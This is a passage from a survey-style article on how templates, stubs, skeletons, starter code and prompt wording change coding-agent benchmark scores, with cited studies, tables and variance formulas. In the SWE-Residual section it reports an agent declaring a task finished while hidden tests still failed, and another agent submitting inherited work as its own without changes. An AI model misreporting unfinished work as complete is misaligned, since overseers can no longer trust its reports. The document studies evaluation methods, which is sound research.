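$$P = C \times A + (1 - C) \times F$$

Withholding names lowers *F* as well as *A*, because a wrong program with the wrong function names also fails. Some of the solutions that SWE-bench Pro's tests stopped accepting may therefore have been wrong anyway, even if the tests rejected them only because of their function names.

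### Interfaces that arrive late

People who use coding agents often start with a vague request and add details when they see the result. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) imitates this with 25 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. The tasks come with complete instructions, which go to a simulated user (a language model) instead of the agent. The simulated user opens with a short, incomplete request, inspects the agent's code and reveals the remaining details one at a time. The tests stay the same, and the simulated user can't see them.

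| Model | Full instructions at the start | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 0.88 |

The conversations were also expensive. GPT-5.5 took 3.9 times as many steps as with full instructions and cost 3.5 times as much.

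Agents here usually received the missing details eventually, whereas those in the SWE-bench Pro ablation never did. In one published example, an agent had to let several independent streams of data share one connection. After the opening request, the simulated user made five corrections, all about the public interface: what a constructor returns, which settings exist, which counters to expose, how to open a stream and how to get its ID. By the end, the agent had much the same information as an agent given the full prompt.

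False negatives should therefore be less of a problem, and the failures suggest they were. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which the researchers regard as likely false negatives. One of these requirements was a detail of an interface. The simulated user asked for a function with two arguments, a web address and a list of allowed hosts, but the tests also called it with the address alone. The agent's function required both arguments, so it raised an error.

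The 12% is a share of labels, and one attempt could have several labels, so we can't use it to calculate *A*. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that false negatives explain most of the drop. Agents in these conversations seem to have solved fewer tasks correctly, even though they received most of the same information.

An interface in the prompt might not have helped by the same amount, because the conversation delays the requirements as well as the interface. It also makes the agent revise its own code repeatedly and remember instructions from many messages ago. An agent could do badly in such a conversation and still be good at designing an interface.

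The simulated user's behaviour also affects scores, but it doesn't fully explain why they are low. With a more cooperative simulated user that provides the requirements when the agent asks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 29.3%, still far below their scores with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.3%, higher than with full instructions, but only by three of the 75 tasks. Changing the model that played the user moved Claude Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 30.7%.

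Agents can still work out a lot from vague instructions. The researchers broke each task into smaller goals and had a model check how many of them appeared in the agent's first plan. The best agents' plans covered more than 80% of the goals. On a task about matching authors in Open Library, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19, although both agents received the same short request. The researchers note that the checking model probably scored the plans too leniently. Even so, the gap shows that a fully detailed prompt can hide a real difference between agents.

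### Signatures and descriptions in smaller tasks

Earlier experiments asked models for single functions, which makes it easier to change one part of the prompt at a time. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) introduced CodePromptEval, a dataset of 221 functions from real Python projects with 32 prompts for each. The prompts cover every combination of five additions: the function's signature, two examples of inputs and outputs, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and an instruction to write as a careful developer would.

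Before running the tests, the researchers renamed each generated function to match the tests, so a wrong name couldn't cause a failure, as it could in SWE-bench Pro. Of the five additions, the signature still had the clearest effect on correctness, followed by the examples. GPT-4o scored 57.5% with both and 47.5% with the plain task description, a ratio of 0.83.

Some of that gap still comes from information about how the tests call the function. Without a signature, functions often failed because they took the wrong number of arguments or took them in the wrong order. Some lacked `self`, the argument through which a Python method receives its object. When the prompt included a signature, failures were more often due to functions that ran but returned the wrong result. Khojah and colleagues point out that a person could fix many of the mismatches faster than they could write a better prompt.

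The gap is much smaller than in SWE-bench Pro, where the ratios were 0.32 and 0.36. We would expect this if wrong names caused much of SWE-bench Pro's drop. The evidence is weak, though, because a single function needs far less design than a change to several files, and SWE-bench Pro's ablation also removed the requirements.

The signature also had drawbacks. It made the models' code more similar to the original programmers' code, and Khojah and colleagues warn that it limits a model's range of solutions. Among functions that passed their tests, those from prompts with signatures or examples also had more code smells (signs of poor style or likely maintenance problems). The researchers think this is partly because the additions let models solve harder problems, but they consider the difference too large for that to be the only reason.

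Nobody seems to have repeated the signature test with newer models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) replicated part of the study but left out the signature. It did retest examples, which also reveal something about a function's inputs and outputs. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the original study but by only 1.3 in the replication, where all of GPT-4o's scores were lower. The benefit of examples may be less reliable than the first study suggested.

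BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, has two versions of every prompt. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) explains that *Complete* contains a detailed docstring with parameter types, usage examples and notes, while *Instruct* condenses this into a short request like one a person might type. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found models did worse with *Instruct*. The two versions differ in length, format and detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

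*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder models with prompts ranging from minimal to very detailed. The details that seemed to matter most were explicit descriptions of inputs and outputs, the handling of edge cases, and step-by-step breakdowns. The descriptions of inputs and outputs are partly grading information, while the breakdowns give the kind of help a TODO comment gives.

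For whole libraries, the closest thing to a complete set of comparisons is an October 2026 study by Polandra and colleagues. They tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction: an overview of the library, descriptions of its functions, implementation details, testing advice and steps for rebuilding it. The model that had written each instruction file rebuilt the library in a folder containing only that file, and the researchers graded the result with the library's original tests. With two models and five libraries, this made 310 attempts.

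Gemma 4 never passed all of a library's tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13.0% of its attempts. For each kind of instruction, the table shows GPT-5.4's results in the 80 attempts that included it.

| Kind of instruction | Attempts that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding steps | 16.25% |
| Testing advice | 12.5% |
| Function descriptions | 11.25% |
| Overview | 7.5% |
| Implementation details | 6.25% |

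Function descriptions are the closest of the five to an interface, yet attempts that included them did slightly worse than the overall average. This doesn't establish that withholding them was harmless, because the experiment didn't reliably withhold anything. The researchers warn that a file meant to contain one kind of instruction sometimes contained others, so a file of rebuilding steps could easily have named the library's functions.

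Rebuilding steps also beat testing advice by only three attempts out of 80, and the researchers ran each combination just once per model and library. All five libraries were "trivial" by the study's definition, meaning no function had more than ten independent paths through its code. The design would be more informative with larger libraries, repeated runs and instruction files that people had checked for leaks.

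### Regrading by behaviour

None of these experiments measures *C* and *A* separately. To do that, an evaluator would have to keep the solutions that agents wrote without an interface and grade them again by what they do, regardless of the names they use. For SWE-bench Pro, the experiment could go like this:

1. Choose tasks that the agent can solve with the full prompt, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the missing information. *LHAW* (2026), which studies how agents deal with incomplete instructions, starts this way. Its 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks are ones that three models each solved at least once in three attempts.
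2. Run the agent with four prompts: the problem statement alone, the statement with the requirements, the statement with the interface, and all three parts. The requirements must not contain names that belong in the interface.
3. Grade every solution with the original tests, then grade it again by behaviour. The second grader shouldn't know which prompt the agent had.
4. Calculate *C* from the second set of grades, and *A* from the share of correct solutions that the original tests accepted.

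The full-prompt solutions also need regrading, because *A* may be below 100% even for them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), for example, describes a method for finding tests in such benchmarks that require more than the prompt states.

With the problem statement alone, GPT-5 passed the original tests on about 61 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. If regrading found that 180 of its solutions were correct, *C* would be 25% and *A* 34%, and the false-negative explanation would be largely right. If regrading found only 70 correct solutions, *C* would be 10% and *A* 87%, which would mean that the requirements and interface had been supplying much of what the agent would otherwise have to work out itself.

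Grading by behaviour is the hard part. If an agent has written the right function under another name, the evaluator can add a few lines of code that connect the expected name to the actual one. Khojah and colleagues' renaming was a simple version of this. This fix doesn't work when the agent has divided the program differently. In the Open Library task, an agent might fetch and process a Google Books record in a single function, so a test of the separate processing function would have nothing to call. The evaluator would then have to rewrite the test, as Chen and colleagues did for Repo0, or test the program from outside by sending the server an ISBN and checking which record it stores.

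## Experiments that change how much code is left to write

If an evaluator keeps every name and signature and changes only the number of empty functions, the tests can always find the functions they call, which avoids the main problem with withholding an interface. But each additional empty function also makes the task longer and removes code the agent could have learned from, so a falling score can have several causes.

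### Removing functions from research code

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoExperiment, which uses the code behind four machine learning papers. They picked 85 functions that the papers' experiments depend on, averaging 26 lines each. In each task, they replaced the bodies of one to five of these functions with a line that raises an error. The agent gets the rest of the code, the paper without its numerical results, and a command that runs the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. An attempt passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

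There are 85 tasks with one function missing. With more functions missing, there are thousands of possible combinations, so the researchers drew a random sample of 94 to 100 tasks at each level. The last column of the table squares the first score to show the score we would expect with two functions missing if the second were just another independent chance to fail.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, if independent |
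|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Scores kept falling as more functions were removed, and most models were close to zero at five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gets much harder as it approaches replication from scratch. But multiplying the success rates for single functions explains most of the drop from one function to two, and the rest amounts to at most five tasks out of 94. An agent that succeeds 36.5% of the time on one function would succeed 0.6% of the time on five, even if the missing functions didn't make each other harder to write. At 95% per function, which is closer to what we might expect from a strong model today, it would succeed 77% of the time on five. How steeply scores fall therefore depends heavily on how good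 the agent is at single functions.

Several other things changed along with the number of blanks, including the average number of experiments that had to match, which rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per task. The limits stayed at 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1, although attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $0.90 on average.

The mix of papers also changed with the number of blanks. All the blanks in a task come from the same paper, and the paper with the most functions offers far more combinations than the others. It supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39% of the single-function tasks, but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. A random sample of five-function tasks therefore mostly tests one paper's code. Even five-function tasks leave most of the original program in place, so they are still far from replication.

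Longer tasks are harder even when no code has been blanked out. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code from a project. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often on tasks whose reference solutions deleted more lines or changed more files.

An evaluator could separate some of these effects by testing each function the agent wrote on its own, with the original code restored for the others. If functions passed this test as often when the agent had five blanks to fill as when it had one, the overall score would be falling because all the functions have to work at once. If they passed less often, the agent would be missing something it needed, such as time or the surrounding code.

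### What the surrounding code reveals

In one published AutoExperiment task, the missing method calculates the penalty an image classifier receives for relying on parts of a picture outside a marked box. The paper gives the formula, and the code gives much of the rest, including a docstring listing the inputs, neighbouring classes that calculate similar penalties, and a helper called `get_bb_mask` that turns a box's coordinates into a mask. The agent, running on GPT-4o, called the helper and needed to write only a few lines.

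Clues in the remaining code can make the paper almost unnecessary. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer the missing code from other functions and tended to imitate the style of nearby code more than they followed the paper. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed, and with four missing, agents without it failed every task.

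Removing the surrounding code hurt performance more. In a separate test, the pass rate was 13.9% when the model saw no other code, 36.1% when it saw all of it, and 41.7% when it saw only relevant pieces picked out by a search. So a score on a task with one blank may mostly measure how well an agent reads code, even though the benchmark's stated purpose is to test whether agents can implement ideas from a paper.

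The same doubt applies to other benchmarks that blank out research code. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue of benchmarks, *ResearchCodeBench* has 212 items, and the model sees both the paper and the file around the gap. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. In each task, the model writes one function or method, given its signature, the paper's description of the algorithm and the rest of the repository. To learn how much a model relies on the paper, an evaluator would have to run these tasks without it, as Kim and colleagues did.

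### One function, one file or a whole repository

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has tasks of four sizes, made from the same 58 open-source repositories. The agent writes a whole repository from a description alone, a whole repository from a description and a skeleton, one file, or one function. The skeleton keeps the folders, expected files, public interfaces and build settings. For whole repositories, the tests use public entry points such as commands and functions, and don't depend on a particular internal structure.

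The table shows how many repositories passed every test with and without a skeleton. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.4. (This Codex is not the 2021 model of the same name.)

| Language | Repositories | Claude Code, no skeleton | Claude Code, skeleton | Codex, no skeleton | Codex, skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
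| Go | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Java | 11 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| JavaScript | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Python | 13 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 13 | 18 | 12 | 17 |

The skeleton helped overall, but both Claude Code and Codex did worse with it in C++ and Java. Although it left the agents less to decide, it also more than doubled the cost, from about $49 to $103 for Claude Code and from $15 to $37 for Codex.

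Many of the failures happened before any test could run. Without a skeleton, 74.1% of Claude Code's repositories and 63.8% of Codex's compiled. With one, only 62.1% and 60.3% did. Claude Code's working Java builds fell from nine to three. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the skeleton's fixed folders, interfaces and dependencies, since code that doesn't match them can break the build. Some of the skeletons may also have been difficult or impossible to build on, which might explain why the two agents had exactly the same build rate with the skeleton in four of the five languages.

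At the smaller sizes, more missing code didn't always mean a lower score. When GPT-5.4 worked from a prompt alone, without exploring the repository, it completed 55.3% of files and 48.8% of functions, although the average file was about 900 lines long and the average function 29. The file and function tasks were different sets, so Yang and colleagues also compared 1,891 functions that the models had written both alone and as part of a whole file. They moved each function from the generated file into the original repository and ran the same tests on it as on the version written alone.

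| Model | Function written alone | Same function written as part of its file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 51.6% |

Each function the model wrote as part of a file had to work with the original versions of the file's other functions, so the gain can't come from the model's functions being compatible with each other. It probably comes from the prompt, which contained the file's skeleton and described the purpose of every function in it. The model had more code to write, but the fuller explanation seems to have mattered more.

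### Scoring the parts and the whole

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for both complete problems and the steps within them. It contains 80 research problems from the natural sciences and mathematics, which scientists split into 338 subproblems. Each subproblem is a function with a header and a docstring. To solve a main problem, a model has to get all the functions right and combine them correctly.

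The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of subproblems but only 4.6% of main problems. Models get the scientists' subproblems in both cases, so the gap doesn't show how much they benefit from having someone else divide up the work. Tian and colleagues say the main problems require the ability to find the steps, but the main-problem score doesn't test whether models could do that themselves. A test of that ability would give the model only the description of the main problem, which already specifies the inputs and outputs.

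Much of the gap between subproblem and main-problem scores came from faulty grading. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had experts check the 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could cause a correct solution to fail. Failing one subproblem fails the whole problem, and the defects affected 91% of main problems. Correcting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 58.2% to 98.3% on subproblems and from 23.4% to 92.2% on main problems, narrowing the gap from 35 points to 6.

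The size of the gap also depends on how errors are spread across problems. GPT-5.5 solved 95.1% of the corrected subproblems. Each main problem has about 4.5 subproblems on average, so if the errors had been scattered randomly, it would have solved roughly 80% of the main problems. It solved 90.6%, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few of them.

Hu and colleagues also removed the scientific background from the prompts while keeping the function headers and docstrings. GPT-5.5's scores fell to 82.6% on subproblems and 65.6% on main problems. The amount of code to write was the same, so the drop came only from losing the background.

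Some of that explanation only repeated what was already in the prompt. One problem specified an unusual version of an equation, and three models replaced it with the textbook version. They used the unusual version when the background restated it next to the function they had to write. A TODO comment could help in the same way, by putting an instruction where the model will use it.

ClassEval, an older benchmark, keeps the total amount of code fixed and varies how much the model writes at once. It has 100 Python classes with a total of 410 methods (functions that belong to a class). *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), which uses the benchmark, describes three ways to fill in a class skeleton: all at once, one method at a time with the earlier methods shown, or each method with none of the others shown.

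DeepSeek-V3 completed 23% of classes on the original benchmark when it wrote one method at a time. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) reports that this rose to 46% after its researchers cleaned up the specifications and tests, almost the same as the 47% for writing the whole class at once. Writing each method without seeing the others still gave worse results, because the methods were often inconsistent in their names and shared data. Chen and colleagues found very low scores for isolated pieces in ClassEval-Pro, which fits this pattern. Splitting up the writing seems to do little harm as long as the model can see what it has already written.

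### Starter solutions and the scores they produce

A starter solution has no blanks, so the evaluator has to measure improvement instead of completion. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, took seven competitions from machine learning conferences and gave agents working code with a simple baseline method. Agents could edit only the folder that holds the method. If *s* is the starter's result, *f* the agent's final result and *r* a reference result, in this case the best human entry, the score is

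$$\frac{f-s}{r-s} = 1-\frac{r-f}{r-s}$$

A score of 0 means the agent did not improve on the starter, and 1 (or 100%) means it matched the reference. Zhang and colleagues cite RE-Bench, an earlier set of seven machine learning research tasks, as a source for this scale.

Suppose the reference solution classifies 90% of images correctly. The table shows how the starter changes the score for two agents, whose final programs reach 80% and 92%.

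| Starter's accuracy | Score for a final 80% | Score for a final 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 105% |
| 70% | 50% | 110% |
| 78% | 17% | 117% |

The final programs are equally good in every row. A better starter lowers the score of an agent that falls short of the reference and raises the score of one that beats it, because it shrinks the distance between starter and reference that counts as 100%. In practice, a better starter might also lead to a better final program, so a real agent's score could rise or fall.

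The scale can't change how agents rank on a single task, because they all have the same starter and reference. It can change their ranking when evaluators average over tasks, because small differences in performance become large differences in score on tasks where the starter and reference are close. Zhang and colleagues report an average of −5.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst of five models, even though it was the best on most tasks. Its average was this low because it scored −94.7% on one task. Without that task, its average would have been 9.7%, close to the 9.9% of the overall leader, Gemini-exp-1206.

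Weak starter code can also make an agent look good. In a task to find hidden triggers in a language model, the baseline was little better than random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.9% on this task, its best result by far.

Other evaluations handle the extremes differently. *MELD* (2026) limits scores to between 0 and 1, and all five systems it compares score 1 on a task to predict who survived the *Titanic*, because they all beat the human reference. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) has no upper reference. It reports the percentage improvement over a published baseline and counts any result worse than the baseline as zero. By that measure, the agent that reached 80% in the example above would score 60% with the weakest starter and about 3% with the strongest. Comparing such scores therefore requires the raw results of both the starter and the agent.

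### Whether agents stay close to the code they are given

A starter might also influence which solutions an agent considers. The best evidence comes from *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents attempted the same tasks starting from either the original project or the project as an earlier agent had left it. The earlier agent had declared the task finished even though hidden tests still failed. The new agent got the original request and no warning that anything was wrong.

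Most of the inherited work was nearly complete. On DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks, the median starting point already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet all five agents did much worse starting from inherited work than from the original project.

| Agent's model | Original project | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
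| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started again. In failed attempts, the agents kept between 86.4% and 98.6% of the earlier agent's lines. They also rarely changed files that the earlier agent hadn't. When the reference solution changed such a file, the new agents changed it in 40.5% to 47.9% of attempts from the original project, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of attempts from inherited work. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the project's visible tests, and submitted the work as its own without changing a file. When it started from the original project, it had passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests.

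This is strong evidence that existing code can limit what an agent does, but most templates probably have a smaller effect. Li and colleagues deliberately selected work that looked finished but wasn't, whereas a stub is visibly incomplete, and an agent given a starter solution usually knows that its job is to improve it. In 11 of the 30 failed attempts that the researchers examined, GPT-6 Sol failed even though it had identified the earlier agent's mistake and tried to fix it.

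Agents also copy patterns from existing code into new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that every agent it tested reproduced security flaws already in a project. When the agents reviewed their own work, they identified the flaws they had introduced 69.9% of the time on average, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the flaws. They attributed 76.5% of their unsafe choices to following the existing code, although a model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate.

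*When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of how groups of agents explore possible designs, suggests that supplied material narrows agents' choices when they would otherwise have tried many approaches. When they would all have settled on the same default, an example of a different approach can lead them to consider alternatives. An evaluator could test the effect of starter solutions by starting an agent from each of two solutions that score equally well but use different methods, and checking how often the final program keeps the starter's method.

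## How templates affect the spread of scores

Agents tend to stay close to the code they start from, so a skeleton should make repeated attempts at a task more alike. The scores may still vary more than they would without one. Separating four kinds of variation, three in the scores and one in the programs, helps explain why.

| Variation between | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
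| Runs | Model, harness, task and template | Chance events, such as which words the model happens to pick |
| Tasks | Model, harness and style of template | The task |
| Wordings | Model, harness, task and the information in the template | Names, comments and layout |
| Solutions | The task | How the agent builds the program |

### Similar programs, different scores

An agent might attempt the log summariser ten times with the behaviour-only prompt and write ten quite different programs, all of which fail because none has a function called `summarise` in a file called `logsum.py`. The scores then don't vary at all. With the stub prompt, the agent might write ten nearly identical programs with the same four functions. If five happen to break ties alphabetically and pass, and the other five return "disk full" and fail, the scores are as spread out as pass/fail scores can be.

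If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and an attempt passes with probability *p*, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when all attempts fail or all pass, and it peaks at 0.25 when half pass. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's pass rate is 8.4% with the problem statement alone and 25.9% with the full prompt, so the variance rises from 0.077 to 0.192. If we treat the 731 public tasks as independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the overall score) is the square root of the variance divided by 731, or about 1.0 percentage point for the short prompt and 1.6 for the full one.

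Deng and colleagues say agents submit more diverse solutions with the short prompt, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, the full prompt narrowed the range of programs while widening the spread of scores.

The wider spread doesn't make the full prompt a worse test, because the score tripled while the standard error grew by only about 60%. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was 1.4 times the standard error of the difference with the full prompt but only 0.1 times with the short one. Neither lead is conclusive by this calculation, which doesn't account for both models attempting the same tasks.

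Above a pass rate of 50%, extra help lowers the variance. On SciCode's main problems, giving GPT-5.5 the scientific background raised its score from 65.6% to 90.6% and cut the variance from 0.226 to 0.085.

The formula also mixes variation between runs with variation between tasks. An agent with a 50% pass rate might solve the same half of the tasks every time, in which case repeated runs would give identical scores, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs.

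*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for each of six pairings of model and harness at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). The gap between a set-up's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and a temperature of zero didn't remove it. From these figures, we estimate that variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of $p(1-p)$ for the model Devstral 2, which scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and about half for the model DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If this share was the same with both prompts on SWE-bench Pro, the run variance was about 2.5 times as large with the full prompt. Testing this would require repeating the ablation several times.

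Giving agents a working starter solution doesn't guarantee consistent results either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each, always with the same starter, and scored the final programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Since every agent had a starter, the experiment can't show whether results would have varied more without one.

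There is less evidence on how far a skeleton narrows the range of solutions. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, giving the model a signature made its functions more similar to the original programmers' code, even with the signature lines excluded from the comparison. For Llama 3, average similarity ranged from 7.5% with the plain task description to 16.8% with the prompt that raised it most. Similarity to one reference solution is only a rough guide to how much a model's attempts resemble one another.

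Agents may not vary their solutions much even when they are free to. *DivAlgo* (2026) found that sampling many answers from a model isn't enough to produce a wide range of algorithms, and that prompts designed to elicit variety work considerably better. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs from the same model were much more alike than programs from different models, while using the same prompting strategy raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. Neither result comes from adding or removing a skeleton, but they suggest that a skeleton may mostly replace one design with another when the model has a strong default design.

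### What one template leaves uncertain

An evaluator who uses a single template is also taking a sample of one from all the ways to word it. Suppose the evaluator tests an agent on *I* tasks, uses *J* templates for every task, and runs each combination *K* times. The variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_{TI}^2}{IJ}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{IJK}$$

- $\sigma_T^2$ is the template variance: how much the average over all tasks changes from one wording to another.
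- $\sigma_I^2$ is the task variance: how much tasks differ in difficulty.
- $\sigma_{TI}^2$ is the interaction variance: how much a wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others.
- $\sigma_R^2$ is the run variance: how much the result changes when nothing else does.

Adding tasks shrinks every term except the first, while adding runs shrinks only the last. If a template's wording lowers the agent's score by three points on average, it will still do so after a million tasks, and only a larger *J* reduces that error.

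In an example with invented numbers, the template variance is 0.001, the task variance 0.120, the interaction variance 0.021 and the run variance 0.050. These add up to 0.192, which is $p(1-p)$ at a pass rate of 25.9%.

| Tasks | Templates | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
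| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.5 points |

A thousand attempts spread over five templates give a more precise score than ten thousand attempts with one. But an evaluator who ran 10,000 tasks with one template would probably report a much smaller error, because the usual calculation, $\sqrt{0.192/10{,}000}$, gives 0.4 points, about an eighth of the true error.

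*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms for temperature and the choice of model to this formula. In the paper's simulations, confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed around an average that was slightly off.

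How much this matters depends on the actual template variance. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, using one template would add only one point of error, which most evaluators could ignore.

### Rewording without changing the task

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence of large effects. Changing only the formatting of prompts shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so using the same format for every model didn't make comparisons fair.

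*ReCode* (2022) made similar changes to programming problems, including those in HumanEval. According to *CodeFort* (2024), it replaced words in docstrings with synonyms, rewrote function names in a different style, renamed variables and split lines in two, among other changes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that when the code itself was changed, the model had to finish a partly written function, so these changes are close to rewording a skeleton. The models tested, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, did substantially worse, but they are far weaker than today's models.

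Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray punctuation, extra context and paraphrases to eight benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions. The most harmful change in each category lowered multiple-choice accuracy by an average of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

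They also estimate that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, and more than half on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Messing found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

These figures differ partly because Romanou and colleagues measured how often individual answers changed, whereas Messing measured the variance of the average score. If a new wording turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, a tenth of the answers change but the average doesn't. In the formula above, those flips count toward the interaction variance, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their estimate includes any variation between runs. A typo is also a harsher change than a clean rewording.

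Names and comments can carry information as well as style. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models sometimes reached different conclusions about a piece of code after its variables and functions were renamed, even though its behaviour stayed the same. A stub has no body to show what it does, so its name may matter even more.

Renaming variables can also help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) attributes 14 of the cases it examined (27%) to renamed variables that stopped a model from overfitting. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that externally supplied comments improved generated code mainly because their content was correct. Two TODO comments that give different advice therefore provide different amounts of help, even if they look like two wordings of one template.

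Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment for coding agents in *A Jagged Frontier*. They rewrote the code surrounding 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without changing its behaviour. Some rewrites were ordinary, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an `if`. Others added decoys, such as a useless method named after something in the bug report. They ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

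After the rewrites, the share of successful attempts fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by at most 6.7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in six combinations, when we would expect about one by chance. Three tasks accounted for roughly two-thirds of the largest drop, so the rewrites did serious harm on a few tasks and little on most. They also made agents more expensive to run, raising the cost of a successful attempt on SWE-bench Verified by 4.0% to 22.9%.

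With each harness on each benchmark, the rewrites left the four models in the same order by success rate, except that two models 0.2 points apart swapped places. The ranking by robustness changed with the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points after the rewrites with one harness and 5.5 with the other.

When two models with nearly equal scores swap ranks under a different template, the swap is weak evidence that the template matters, because another run could have produced it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models each attempt 99 programming problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate. Some of the rank changes in *Brittlebench* may also reflect variation between runs. Current evidence suggests that superficial changes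 can reorder coding agents with close scores but rarely overturn a large lead.

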